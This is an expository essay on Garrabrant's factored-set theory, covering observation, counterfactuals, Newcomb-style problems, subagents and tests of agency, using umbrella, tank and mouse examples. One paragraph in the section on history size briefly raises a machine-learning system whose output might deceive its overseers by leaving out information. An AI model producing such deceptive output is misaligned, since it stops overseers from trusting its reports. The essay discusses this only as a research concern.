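*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives an older definition, for Cartesian frames. An agent observes an event if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the event holds and the second when it doesn't. The umbrella agent can combine "always carry" and "never carry" into "carry only in rain", but an agent that can't see the weather has no such option. The older definition applies only to facts that the outcome determines, while the 2021 definition applies to any event.

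### The effect of what the agent cares about

With this extra freedom, an agent's choice can count as observing rain even though the agent can't see the weather and has learned nothing about it. Suppose the agent cares only about whether it gets wet. On a dry day it stays dry whatever it does, so W has only one possible answer and its history is empty. The agent's choice therefore observes rain. The result is sensible as advice, because an agent that doesn't mind carrying an umbrella can assume that it will rain and always carry one.

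A leak in the umbrella passes the same test, because whether the umbrella leaks doesn't affect the weather, and on a dry day it doesn't affect whether someone gets wet. So passing the test is no evidence that something has senses or is an agent. Garrabrant told Filan that he found it useful for the definition to extend to partitions we wouldn't think of as agents.

If W is too fine, the test fails even for an agent with perfect eyesight. Let W record which of the eight worlds is actual. Worlds 5 and 7 are both dry, and the agent carries its umbrella in both, but they differ in what it would have done in rain. W distinguishes them, so r affects W on a dry day and no longer observes rain. Splitting the policy differently doesn't help, because this W always records the unused response as well as the one the agent used.

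An agent might care about its unused responses because others react to them, like the interviewer who reads a job applicant's source code.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

In Gary Drescher's 2006 variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. With the usual figures, given in Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, box A contains $1,000, and box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only box B when it sees that box B is full. Otherwise, box B is empty.

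We can model this with two factors: f, the agent's choice on seeing a full box B, and e, its choice on seeing an empty one. If the predictor is always right, there are four worlds.

| Choice if full, f | Choice if empty, e | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | B only | full | $1,000,000 |
| B only | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | B only | empty | $0 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |

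Let W be the payoff. The history of "Is box B full?" is {f}, so f isn't orthogonal to that question. The first condition therefore fails, and f doesn't observe that the box is full. The second condition holds because f has no further effect on the payoff if the box is empty.

The choice e does observe that the box is empty. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also notes, the prediction depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full, so e can't affect the contents. If the box is full, the payoff is $1,000,000 whatever e is. An agent deciding what to do if it sees an empty box can therefore assume that the box is empty and take both boxes, which earns $1,000 instead of nothing.

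The predictor's rule couldn't simply be to fill box B exactly when the agent ends up taking only that box. Arbital points out that some agents would take both boxes if they saw B full and only B if they saw it empty, so neither a full nor an empty box would fit the rule. For an agent with the reverse responses, either would fit. One combination of f and e would then match no world and another would match two, so f and e wouldn't form a factorisation.

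In the table, no agent ever sees a full box and takes both. Arbital avoids this by letting the predictor make mistakes, for example 1% of the time. We can add a third factor, n, for whether the predictor errs. The history of "Is box B full?" is then {f, n}, so f still fails the first condition, and e still passes both. If the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty, its average payoff is:

- $990,010 if it would take only a full box B (0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000)
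- $11,000 if it would take both (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000)

If a coin toss decides whether to fill box B, f is orthogonal to the contents and observes that the box is full. The agent can assume the million is there and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

Philosophers disagree about what to do when a predictor fills the box. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the most common view is that it is rational to take both boxes, because the million is plainly there, the predictor has left, and the second box adds $1,000. This reasoning holds the contents fixed while the choice varies, which we can't do with f because the first condition fails. The paper also argues that supporters of the two main rival theories would commit in advance to taking one box if they knew they would face the problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the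 same problem as a question about how observations should change beliefs.

Garrabrant's test doesn't settle this dispute, because the result depends on which part of the world we call the agent. Suppose the predictor reads only a character trait, t, and the agent acts on this trait unless its deliberation, k, overrides it. The history of "Is box B full?" is then {t}. The deliberation is orthogonal to the contents and makes no difference if the box is empty, so k observes that the box is full. An agent that identifies with its deliberation can assume the million is there and take both boxes.

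A model of this kind may help explain why *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) recommends taking both boxes in realistic versions of the original closed-box problem, while accepting that a predictor could be quite accurate. Much depends on whether the predictor has access to the agent's deliberation or only to something correlated with its result.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent doesn't affect what it sees, unlike in the transparent Newcomb problem. Omega, a trustworthy and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent had no chance to commit beforehand.

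The model has two factors, the coin and the disposition to pay, p. An agent disposed to pay gets $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, while an agent disposed to refuse gets nothing either way. Before the toss, the expected gain from being disposed to pay is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

The disposition doesn't affect the coin, so the first condition holds for the event "tails". But if the coin lands heads, the payoff depends on p, so the second condition fails and p doesn't observe tails. p doesn't observe the partition into heads and tails either, because it has only two values and can't be split into separate pieces for the two results.

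One of Nesov's readers tried to make the case more ordinary. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000, and your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Another reader replied that the outcomes aren't linked as they are in the original, since Bob might have handed over the winnings whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. If so, your disposition to repay makes no difference when the ticket wins, and it does observe the loss. You may still owe Bob the money, but the reason would be fairness or friendship.

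Other readers objected that the coin had already landed, so paying could only lose $100. Someone replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays in this situation has to pay when it arises. The two sides disagree about whether the heads worlds still count once the agent has seen tails. Garrabrant's second condition assumes that they do, since it concerns what the agent's choice does in worlds where E fails. Someone who cares only about the actual world will see no reason to accept this condition, and will find it odd to say that an agent looking at a coin doesn't observe how it landed.

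Even those who accept the condition can't infer from its failure that the agent should pay. A reader imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, being disposed to pay is better only if (1 − q) × $4,950 is greater than q × $10,000, which requires q to be below about 33%. The condition fails for every value of q. Its failure means that the agent can't ignore the other worlds, but the agent still has to work out what happens in them.

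### Noisy senses and partial views

Suppose the umbrella agent's window is dirty and shows the wrong weather on 10% of days. The agent now uses r when it looks rainy and d when it looks dry. On a dry day that looks rainy, r determines whether the agent carries the umbrella, so r no longer observes rain. But r does observe that it looks rainy, because r has no effect when it looks dry. Under the definition, then, the agent observes how the weather looks, which seems reasonable. However, r would also fail to observe rain if the window misled the agent on only one day in a billion, and the definition doesn't measure how much better that window is than the dirty one.

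The definition works well for some kinds of partial information. If the weather can be rain, snow or dry, and the agent can tell only whether something is falling, it has one response for both rain and snow. That response can't be the piece for rain or the piece for snow, because it matters in both. The agent therefore observes whether anything is falling, but not whether the weather is rain, snow or dry.

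Whether the coarser question is enough depends on W. Garrabrant suggests that a simpler description is a good substitute for a detailed one if it screens off the detailed one from everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares only about carrying the umbrella and getting wet, and the umbrella works equally well in rain and snow, knowing whether anything is falling is enough.

An agent that sees only the morning clouds observes the clouds, but the test can't show how much they reveal about rain. We need probabilities to measure that.

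Small effects cause a similar problem. Suppose Omega keeps its side of the deal on heads only with probability ε. The expected gain from being disposed to pay is then $5,000 × ε − $50, which is positive only if ε is above 1%. If ε is one in a million, the agent does better by refusing, even as judged before the toss, and it could have assumed tails without losing anything. But the payoff on heads still depends on p, so the second condition fails just as it does with a reliable Omega.

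### Orthogonality as an assumption

Garrabrant suggests that agents assume orthogonality in order to decide, which would let them treat small effects as zero. In his example, an agent that sees a coin has landed heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails. He considers working with such approximations part of being an embedded agent.

The umbrella agent probably needs such an assumption too. A neighbour who knows that the agent never carries an umbrella in rain might keep a spare by the door, in which case r affects the world on dry days as well. If the agent cares even slightly about whether the spare is there, r doesn't strictly observe rain. An agent that refused to assume anything false could never reason "it is raining, so I'll take the umbrella". It would have to compare whole policies across every possible world, which an agent smaller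 than the world can't do.

On this reading, the two conditions describe the agent's simplified model of its situation, and an agent can observe something in its model that it doesn't observe in a more accurate one. The agent also needs to know when the simplification is safe. It loses almost nothing by simplifying in the umbrella case but $4,950 on average with a reliable Omega, and Garrabrant gives no rule for telling such cases apart. One could measure the loss by the average payoff the agent gives up, judged before it learns anything. But the agent would need the full model to calculate this exactly, and the simplification was supposed to let it do without that model.

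## Asking what would happen if the agent acted otherwise

To compare an agent's options, we have to know what the world would be like under each of them, although the agent takes only one. A factored space can answer this by changing some factors and leaving the others alone. The tool is the chimera function, which built the hybrid worlds in the earlier proof about histories. Given two worlds s and t and a set C of factors, it produces the world

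χ_C(s, t),

which has the values of s on the factors in C and the values of t on all the others. Garrabrant suggests reading this as surgery on t. We start with t and change the factors in C to match s.

In world 6 of the umbrella model, the day is dry and the agent, following the sensible policy, leaves its umbrella at home. In world 1, it rains and the agent's policy is to carry its umbrella in any weather. If we replace the weather of world 6 with that of world 1, we get world 2, where the agent keeps its sensible policy and carries the umbrella because it rains. If we instead replace the policy of world 6 with that of world 1, we get world 5, where the agent carries its umbrella on a dry day.

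A factored set represents each world as a list of values, one for each factor, and we can change one value without changing the others. If we change the same factors twice, the second change replaces the first, and if we change different factors, the order doesn't matter. Garrabrant told Filan that one can view a factored set as a "theory of intervention" because of these properties.

The surgery doesn't use probabilities. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent certain to take the five got 0/0 when it conditioned on taking the ten. If the agent's choice is a factor, the model contains a world where it takes the ten, and we can reach that world however improbable it is. But the modeler still has to find a factor that can reasonably be called the agent's choice.

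### When changing an answer is well defined

Suppose we want to change the answer to a question X in the world t. We can pick a donor world s that has the answer we want and copy its values on the history of X into t. The new world has that answer because the history determines X. But another donor with the same answer might give a different world.

This can't happen if the answer to X also settles every factor in the history of X. All donors with the same answer then agree on the factors that we copy. Garrabrant calls such a partition counterfactable. In symbols, the condition is

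X = ⋁ h(X),

where ⋁ stands for the common refinement of the factors in the history. If the condition fails, some answer has two donors that differ on a factor in the history, and they produce different worlds.

The weather is counterfactable because it is a factor. The policy is too, because its history is {r, d} and anyone who knows the policy knows both responses. The action isn't counterfactable. Its history is {w, r, d}, and the common refinement of these factors determines which of the eight worlds is actual, but the action determines only whether the agent carries or leaves the umbrella. The counterfactable partitions are the common refinements of sets of factors, so the umbrella model has only eight, out of 4,140 partitions.

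From world 6, "if the agent had carried its umbrella" could therefore lead to any of four worlds. The last column gives the probability of each, given that the agent carries its umbrella, calculated from the earlier figures.

| World | What changes from world 6 | Resulting day | Probability given "carry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weather and d | rain, and the agent always carries | 4% |
| 2 | weather | rain, with the same policy | 83% |
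| 5 | d | dry, and the agent always carries | 10% |
| 7 | r and d | dry, and the agent carries only in dry weather | 3% |

We can't decide the matter by changing as few factors as possible, because worlds 2 and 5 each differ from world 6 in just one factor. About the same dry day, an onlooker could sensibly say "if it had taken its umbrella, it would have been raining", with world 2 in mind, or "if it had taken its umbrella, it would have carried it around all day for nothing", with world 5 in mind.

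Such cases are common in everyday language. The blog post *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* discusses what we mean by "what if Mr. Smith had won the last election?". We might imagine a different final count, different votes, or different thoughts in the voters' heads. Each version changes something we meant to keep fixed. For example, if only the count changes, somebody may discover the error.

The post makes a similar point about the weather. To ask how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain, we imagine the weather as rainy instead of sunny. But if we physically replaced a block of air with a rain cloud, its sudden appearance would alarm the picnickers. The weather is counterfactable in the umbrella model only because the model includes nothing that determines the weather. If the model had factors for yesterday's winds and pressures, "Does it rain?" would probably be too coarse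 to determine its own history. The post concludes that the hard part is matching our concepts to physical reality. A modeller has already done this, well or badly, by the time they have chosen the factors.

### When only some consequences matter

Often the choice between donors makes no difference to anything we care about. Garrabrant calls X counterfactable relative to W if

⋁ h(X) is orthogonal to W given X.

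In other words, X screens off its own history from W. We can then copy the history from any donor with the right answer to X. The resulting worlds may differ, but the answer to W is the same in all of them.

A staircase light has a switch at each end of the stairs, and current reaches the bulb exactly when the switches are in different positions. The model has three factors, one for each switch and one for whether the bulb works. The answer to the question X, "Are the switches in different positions?", is the parity of the two switch positions. X isn't counterfactable, because it has two possible answers while the switches have four combinations of positions.

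Now let W be "Is the staircase lit?". If the switches differ, W depends only on the bulb, and if they match, the staircase is dark whatever the bulb's state. Either way, W shares no factor with the positions of the switches, so X is counterfactable relative to W. If both switches start down and the bulb works, flipping either one turns the light on. If W also recorded the position of the upstairs switch, it would matter which one we flipped, and X would no longer be counterfactable relative to W.

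In the eight-world model, the umbrella agent's action is counterfactable only relative to a W that depends on nothing but the action. Given that the agent carries its umbrella, the history of the finest partition contains all three factors, so W can be orthogonal to that partition only if W has a single possible answer. The same holds given that the agent leaves its umbrella.

### Counterfactuals for events

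Garrabrant later gave a version of the definition for single events. An event E is counterfactable relative to W if, given that E holds, W is orthogonal to every question that comes before "Does E hold?" in structural time.

This version can treat an agent's two options differently. Let W be whether the umbrella agent gets wet, and suppose the umbrella never leaks. The event "carry" is counterfactable relative to W, since the agent stays dry in all four worlds where it carries the umbrella. The event "leave" isn't, since the agent gets wet in worlds 3 and 4 but not in worlds 6 and 8. So "if it had taken its umbrella, it would have stayed dry" has a clear meaning, but "if it had left its umbrella, it would have got wet" needs more detail before it has one.

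Garrabrant thinks the problem arises because events like "leave" are not specific enough. Someone who knows what would follow from doing X and from doing Y may still not know what would follow from "doing X or Y". He therefore proposes replacing such an event E with a more specific one that is counterfactable and no later than E in structural time, so that the added detail comes only from the history of E. Such an event always exists, because we can specify every factor in that history. The difficulty is that there are usually several.

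He then shows that evidential and causal decision theory amount to two ways of choosing. In evidential decision theory, an option's value depends on what we would expect on learning that the agent had taken it, while in causal decision theory it depends on what the option would cause.

For the evidential version, we need a probability distribution that gives every world a positive probability. We divide E into pieces by the values of the factors in its history, pick one of the pieces at random according to their probabilities given E, and copy that piece's values. For "carry", each piece is a single world, with the probabilities in the table. Starting from world 6, a dry day, we end up on a rainy day 87% of the time.

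The causal version requires a factored space that comes from a causal graph. Garrabrant uses one factor per variable, and the factor's value specifies how the variable responds to every combination of its parents' values. To make the agent carry its umbrella, we set the umbrella variable's factor to the constant response "carry, whatever the weather". Garrabrant and colleagues use separate factors for the responses, so in their construction we set both r and d to "carry". This takes us from world 6 to world 5, and the weather stays dry.

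The two versions can give opposite advice. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 10, and we compare "carry" with "leave" without knowing the weather:

- On the evidential version, carrying costs 1. An agent that leaves its umbrella gets wet 8.3% of the time (0.06 / 0.725), which costs 0.83 on average, so leaving is better.
- On the causal version, carrying also costs 1. An agent forced to leave its umbrella in all weathers gets wet on 30% of days, which costs 3, so carrying is better.

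Leaving the umbrella looks cheap on the evidential version because this agent mostly does so when it's dry.

If the options are instead the four policies, the two versions agree. Both give an average cost of 1 for always carrying, 0.3 for carrying only in rain, 3.7 for carrying only in dry weather and 3 for never carrying. Garrabrant states, without a full proof, that the two theories recommend the same choice whenever both apply and the agent is choosing among counterfactable events.

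He thinks both versions add the wrong detail in the harder cases, and that the right choice depends on how the agent reaches its decision. In the earlier example, each of two machines reports the output p of a shared program unless it makes an error. Suppose p is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect", each machine errs 10% of the time, and both have just defected without an error. On the evidential version, if the first machine had cooperated, the second would have cooperated with probability 90%, because the first machine's cooperation would most likely have come from p. On the causal version, the second would still have defected. Garrabrant's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people with similar minds, whose reasoning is partly shared and partly private. He expects the right answer to lie between the two extremes, but gives no method for working out how much of a decision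 belongs to each part.

### How large is a real history?

One reader raised the serious practical objection that if a counterfactable event must settle its whole history, it may have to describe nearly the entire planet. The Earth is small compared with the distance light travels in a day, so almost everything that happened on it yesterday could have influenced an event today. Another reader replied that the real world is fairly modular, and that most of it has little bearing on any given event.

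Garrabrant answered that the definition suits an agent that chooses a policy before seeing anything, though choosing a policy this way is already too much to compute. Other agents could condition on what they know. For example, two prisoners could condition on everything that happened before their jailers put them in separate cells, which would make the histories much smaller. He also suggested measuring histories within a high-level model and treating counterfactability as a matter of degree.

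The umbrella model shows that conditioning can help. Given dry weather, the history of the action is only {d}, and the action determines d. Within the dry worlds, we can then change the action in only one way, which takes world 6 to world 5. The method works here because the agent can't affect the weather. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, conditioning on a full box leaves only worlds where the agent takes one box, so we have no other action to switch to.

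Garrabrant also applied the idea to an opaque machine-learning system whose output might be deceptive. Ideally, the output should screen off its history from everything we care about, so that it leaves out no important information the system has. A reader pointed out that a complete record of the computation would meet this condition and still be useless to someone who couldn't interpret it. Garrabrant agreed, and said that our understanding of the output, rather than the output itself, has to screen off the history.

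### The loop between a forecast and its effects

So far we have changed an agent's choice from outside. An agent that plans also asks what would happen, and acts on the answer. Filan gave Garrabrant the example of someone playing the board game Go. What will happen determines what the player expects, the player's expectation determines the move, and the move determines what will happen. If we draw each "determines" as an arrow, we get a loop.

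MIRI's *Saving Time* proposes resolving the loop by treating the forecast as a coarser version of the effects. A coarser partition never has a larger history than a finer one, so the forecast can't be strictly later than the effects. This rules out one arrow of the loop, but the forecast, the decision and the effects could still all be simultaneous. Putting them in strict order requires at least three factors.

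In this example, the three factors are the weather w, whether the agent mistakenly does the opposite of what it intended, and whether the umbrella leaks. The agent intends to carry its umbrella exactly when it would otherwise get wet.

| Stage | Question | History |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Would the agent get wet without an umbrella? | {w} |
| Decision | Does the agent carry its umbrella? | {w, slip} |
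| Effects | Did it rain, did the agent carry its umbrella, and did it get wet? | {w, slip, leak} |

Each history contains the one above it plus one more factor, so the forecast is strictly before the decision and the decision is strictly before the effects. The forecast is also coarser than the effects, because someone who knows how the day turned out knows whether it rained. The forecast and the effects are now two different partitions, so there is no loop.

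The strict order depends on the agent being imperfect. If it never slips, its decision is the same partition as its forecast. The decision and the effects have the same history if the umbrella never leaks, or if the agent inspects it for leaks before deciding, because "leak" then belongs to the history of the decision too. The effects come strictly after the decision only if they depend on something that the decision doesn't depend on.

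### Forecasts that can be wrong

A forecast that is sometimes wrong isn't a coarser version of the weather, and Garrabrant conceded to Filan that the ordering for coarse versions doesn't extend to noisy approximations. One reader of *Saving Time* made the objection more concrete, arguing that a buggy trading program acts on its records and its mistakes, so it seems odd to say that the future causes its trades.

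We can model a fallible forecast by letting the agent judge from the morning clouds. Rain now depends on two factors, the clouds and whether the weather turns later in the day. The history of the forecast is {clouds}, that of the decision is {clouds, slip}, and that of the effects is {clouds, turn, slip, leak}. Each history is still strictly contained in the next, but the forecast is no longer coarser than the effects, because a cloudy morning can lead to a dry afternoon.

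The reader seems to be right about cases like this. The history of rain is {clouds, turn}, so rain is neither before nor after the decision. The forecast comes before the decision because the agent acts on the clouds, and nothing in the future has to act on the past. If we keep the forecast and the weather apart from the start, there is no loop to remove. Coarsening is needed when the forecast can't differ from the fact it describes, because the two are then the same partition in a factored space.

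Not every forecast comes before the effects, either. Suppose a neighbour sometimes misreads the clouds and nobody acts on the neighbour's forecast. The forecast then depends on a factor for misreading that the effects don't depend on, and the effects depend on several factors that the forecast doesn't, so neither comes before the other.

### Predictors that copy the agent

If the predictor in the original Newcomb problem is always right, the prediction and the choice are the same partition. Suppose this choice is the only factor. Then there are two worlds, one where the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and one where it takes both and gets $1,000. The choice is counterfactable, and changing it takes us from one world to the other. Someone who favours taking both boxes has a third world in mind, where the agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. The chimera function can't produce this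 world because the modeller excluded it by making the predictor infallible, so its absence doesn't refute the argument for taking both boxes.

MIRI's post puts an abstract version of the action before the filling of the boxes. We can do the same by adding a factor, manner, for how the agent acts, such as which hand it uses. The prediction "one box" or "both boxes" has the history {choice}, and a full description of the act has the history {choice, manner}, so the prediction is strictly earlier. If the predictor also copied the manner, its prediction and the full act would again be the same partition, so there would be no loop, but neither would be earlier than the other in structural time.

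An agent that can see a prediction of itself raises a further problem. Suppose a neighbour pins a note to the agent's door that always correctly says whether the agent will carry its umbrella. An agent disposed to do the opposite of what it says would fit no world, and an agent disposed to obey it would fit two. So we can't make the agent's responses to the note free factors, as with the impossible rule for the predictor in transparent Newcomb.

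Garrabrant told Filan that such a prediction has to leave something out, partly because the agent could act against it and partly because a full simulation of the agent wouldn't fit inside the agent's own computation. For example, the agent might read in the note only that it will take some protection against the rain, and then choose between an umbrella and a raincoat. If "protection or none" is one factor and "umbrella or raincoat" is another, the prediction is strictly before the full decision, and every combination of values describes a world. But the agent's response to the note can affect only what the note doesn't predict.

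*Saving Time* extends the proposal to a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and an argument based on Löb's theorem shows that both do. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's. The post suggests that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the detailed running of both programs.

This case is harder to put into a factored space. Whether the proof exists is a mathematical fact, so in a model that contains only logically possible worlds, the question has one answer and an empty history. It is trivially before everything else, as is any question with one answer, and we can't ask what would happen if the answer were different. To make it a factor, we would have to include worlds where the mathematics is different, and then say what else is true in them. Garrabrant hoped to infer which mathematical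 facts depend on which from a reasoner's probabilities for them, but described the theory as "still far from ready" for this.

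## Deciding which parts of the world are agents

A valve determines which of two rainwater tanks a garden tap draws from. We can model this with three factors: whether the valve points left or right, whether the left tank is clean, and whether the right tank is clean. The tap water is clean if the selected tank is clean. This is the eight-world umbrella model with new labels. The valve replaces the weather, the two tanks replace the agent's responses to rain and to dry weather, and the tap water replaces the action.

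Everything the earlier definitions imply about the agent's policy also holds for the two tanks of water, which nobody would call an agent. The contents of the tanks are orthogonal to the valve, so we can draw a boundary with the tanks as the "agent" and the valve as the "environment". In the matching Cartesian frame, the tanks control whether the water is clean. If W records the position of the valve and the state of the water, the tanks also observe the valve.

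Garrabrant deliberately left open which partitions count as agents. He told Filan that he could restrict which ones do but had no good reason to, since part of his aim was to avoid having to make that choice. One advantage is that his definition of observation doesn't depend on a definition of agency, so it avoids disputes about whether things like thermostats and companies are agents.

However, we can use the theory only to describe an agent that someone has already pointed out, not to find one. In the same interview, Garrabrant discussed the problem of checking whether an AI system cares only about the next ten seconds. That requires knowing what the system is optimising for, and in general we can't tell. He also admitted that factored sets had left him a little more confused about how to define an agent.

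### Subagents

One agent can be part of another, as a voter is part of a committee. Garrabrant defines C as a subagent of D in a factored space if D screens off C from W, meaning that C is orthogonal to W given D. He has in mind a large team whose discussions never leave the team. D is the team's official output and C is one member's choice. Once we know the output, learning more about the member tells us nothing more about the world.

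Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, vote on whether to buy a shared umbrella and buy it only if both vote yes. The factors are Ana's vote, Ben's vote and the weather, and D is the result of the vote. Ana also tells a neighbour how she voted. W records whether the flatmates have the umbrella, whether it rains, and what the neighbour hears.

If the vote passes, both voted yes, so each vote's history is empty. If it fails, three of the four combinations of votes remain possible, and the two votes form a single block. The history of Ana's vote is then {Ana, Ben}, and the history of W is {Ana, Ben, weather}. These histories overlap, so Ana isn't a subagent of the team.

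Ben isn't one either, because Ana's leak also gives away information about him, although he has told nobody anything. If each of them votes yes half the time, the probability that Ben voted no, given that the vote failed, is 2/3. This probability rises to 1 if the neighbour hears that Ana voted yes, and falls to 1/2 if the neighbour hears that she voted no.

If Ana keeps her vote to herself, W records only the umbrella and the weather. Whatever the result of the vote, the history of W given that result is then {weather}, and both flatmates are subagents. Alternatively, the leak can be counted as part of the team's output. If D includes what the neighbour hears, D again screens off both votes from W.

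### The definition for Cartesian frames

The older definition of a subagent uses maps between frames. In their paper on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant and colleagues define a morphism from a frame C to a frame D as a pair of functions. One function, g, takes each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent. The other, h, goes backwards and takes each state of D's environment to a state of C's. They must satisfy

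a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a of C's agent and every state f of D's environment, where · and ⋆ give the outcomes in C and D. So choosing a in C leads to the same outcome as choosing g(a) in D.

Let ⊥ be the frame in which the agent picks an outcome and the environment has only one state. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. The morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond exactly to the states of C's environment, so the definition imposes a condition on each state.

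Here is Ana's frame when she doesn't leak her vote. Her environment includes Ben.

| Ana's vote | Ben yes, rain | Ben yes, dry | Ben no, rain | Ben no, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry | none, rain | none, dry |
| No | none, rain | none, dry | none, rain | none, dry |

The team's frame has the rows "buy" and "don't buy" and the columns "rain" and "dry". If Ben votes yes, g takes Ana's "yes" to "buy" and her "no" to "don't buy". If Ben votes no, g takes both to "don't buy". Either way, her vote affects the world only through the team's decision. With the leak, g no longer works when Ben votes no. It would have to take both of Ana's votes to "don't buy", but they lead to different outcomes because the neighbour hears different things.

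Garrabrant told Filan that he arrived at the newer definition because "factoring through" is similar to screening off, but he thought something might have been lost in the change. The most obvious loss is that the relation no longer has a direction. Orthogonality given D is symmetric, so if C is a subagent of D with respect to W, then W is a subagent of D with respect to C. If we cared only about Ana's vote, the umbrella and the weather together would count as a member of the team. The definition for frames doesn't allow this swap.

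Requiring a subagent to come before its team in structural time would prevent the swap in this example, because Ana's vote is strictly before the result and the result is strictly before W. But it would also rule out subagents with private thoughts that never reach the outside world, which Garrabrant wants to allow, because such thoughts depend on factors that the team's output doesn't.

The factored version also isn't transitive. For frames, a subagent of a subagent is always a subagent. An assistant in the sales department, for example, is a subagent of the department and therefore of the company. To see how this fails for factored spaces, we can return to the agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to carry its umbrella, so that rain and carrying are both factors, and add a third factor for a coin that a stranger tosses across town.

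- Carrying is a subagent of the stranger's coin with respect to rain, since the three have no factors in common.
- The stranger's coin is a subagent of "Does the umbrella match the weather?", because it has nothing to do with either.
- Carrying is not a subagent of the question about matching. If we know that the umbrella matches the weather, then whether the agent carries it tells us whether it rains.

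The stranger's coin doesn't belong in this chain, but the definition allows it. The definition also allows odd teams, such as the weather and the umbrella agent's policy, because any two partitions are both subagents of their common refinement.

Frames also cover a kind of subagent that is harder to express with partitions. If the umbrella agent promises never to carry its umbrella in dry weather, it keeps two of its four policies and still faces the same environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent that has made the promise an additive subagent of the original agent. They call a team member like Ana a multiplicative subagent, because the rest of the team becomes part of her environment. They prove that every case of subagency combines the two, with the larger agent first giving up some options and then passing some of the remaining choices to the environment. To represent a team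 member in a factored space, we need only one factor for the member, one for the rest of the team and one for the outside world. A promise has no partition of its own, because a partition of a fixed set of worlds can't lose a part, so we have to condition on the event that the agent keeps its promise.

### Agency as a disagreement about time

Garrabrant usually defined agency as "time travel", meaning that the future affects the past through the agent's model of the future. For example, someone drives to the shop because they are going to eat later. This definition fit awkwardly with factored sets, which he had developed partly to understand time well enough that nothing would need to travel backwards in it.

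He told Filan that he hoped to save the idea with conditional time. X is before Y given an event E if

h(X | E) ⊆ h(Y | E).

This is structural time with conditional histories in place of ordinary ones, and the order can change when we learn something. In the umbrella model, the policy has the history {r, d} and the action has the history {w, r, d}, so the policy is strictly before the action. Given that it rains, the action's history shrinks to {r} and the policy's history stays the same, so the action is strictly before the policy.

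Garrabrant suggested that agents might be the places where different orders of time disagree in this way. He called this "a vague hope", and as it stands it can't be a criterion of agency, because the tanks behave in the same way as the policy. The contents of the two tanks together are strictly before the state of the tap water, but if we know that the valve points left, the water depends only on the left tank and is strictly before the contents of both together. The two models differ only in their labels, so no test that uses only the factors and histories could distinguish the tanks from the policy.

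Reversals are also too easy to produce. The weather is strictly before the action, but if we know that the agent carries its umbrella, the action has an empty history and is strictly before the weather. We can reverse almost any cause and effect by conditioning on the effect. A usable criterion would have to restrict which conditions count.

An agent can also fail to show the reversal. If we merge r and d into a single policy factor, the agent behaves exactly as before, but given rain, its policy and action both depend on that one factor, so neither is strictly before the other. If an agent can't see the weather at all, its policy and action are the same partition, so there is no order between them to reverse.

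### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

One difference between the tanks and a person with an umbrella is that the person would stop carrying it if umbrellas stopped working. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

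Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left.

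To make this a general procedure, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism of its choice. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. Two further checks pick out goals and decisions:

- To find out whether the mouse values something for its own sake, the experimenter cuts off that thing's effects on everything later. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in the model to cut off, and the mouse does respond when the cheese moves, so getting the cheese is the goal.
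- If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, its decision rule stops responding altogether. A mechanism that responded for some purely physical reason would continue to do so.

Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Garrabrant's idea of the future influencing the past, since the mechanism of a later outcome affects the mechanism of an earlier choice. Unlike conditional time, the test distinguishes the tanks from the mouse, because the tanks hold the same water whatever we do to the pipes.

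An ordinary thermostat doesn't count as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers does count as one, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't if nobody trains it further.

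We can't apply this test to the eight-world umbrella model, because it contains no worlds in which umbrellas work differently. We could add a factor k for whether umbrellas keep the rain off, and give the agent a response for each combination of weather and k. The model would then have six factors and 64 worlds. The agent's way of responding to the weather would now have k in its history, so it would still be orthogonal to the weather but no longer to the environment as a whole. The dependence on k that makes the system an agent under this test therefore also weakens the agent's separation from the environment.

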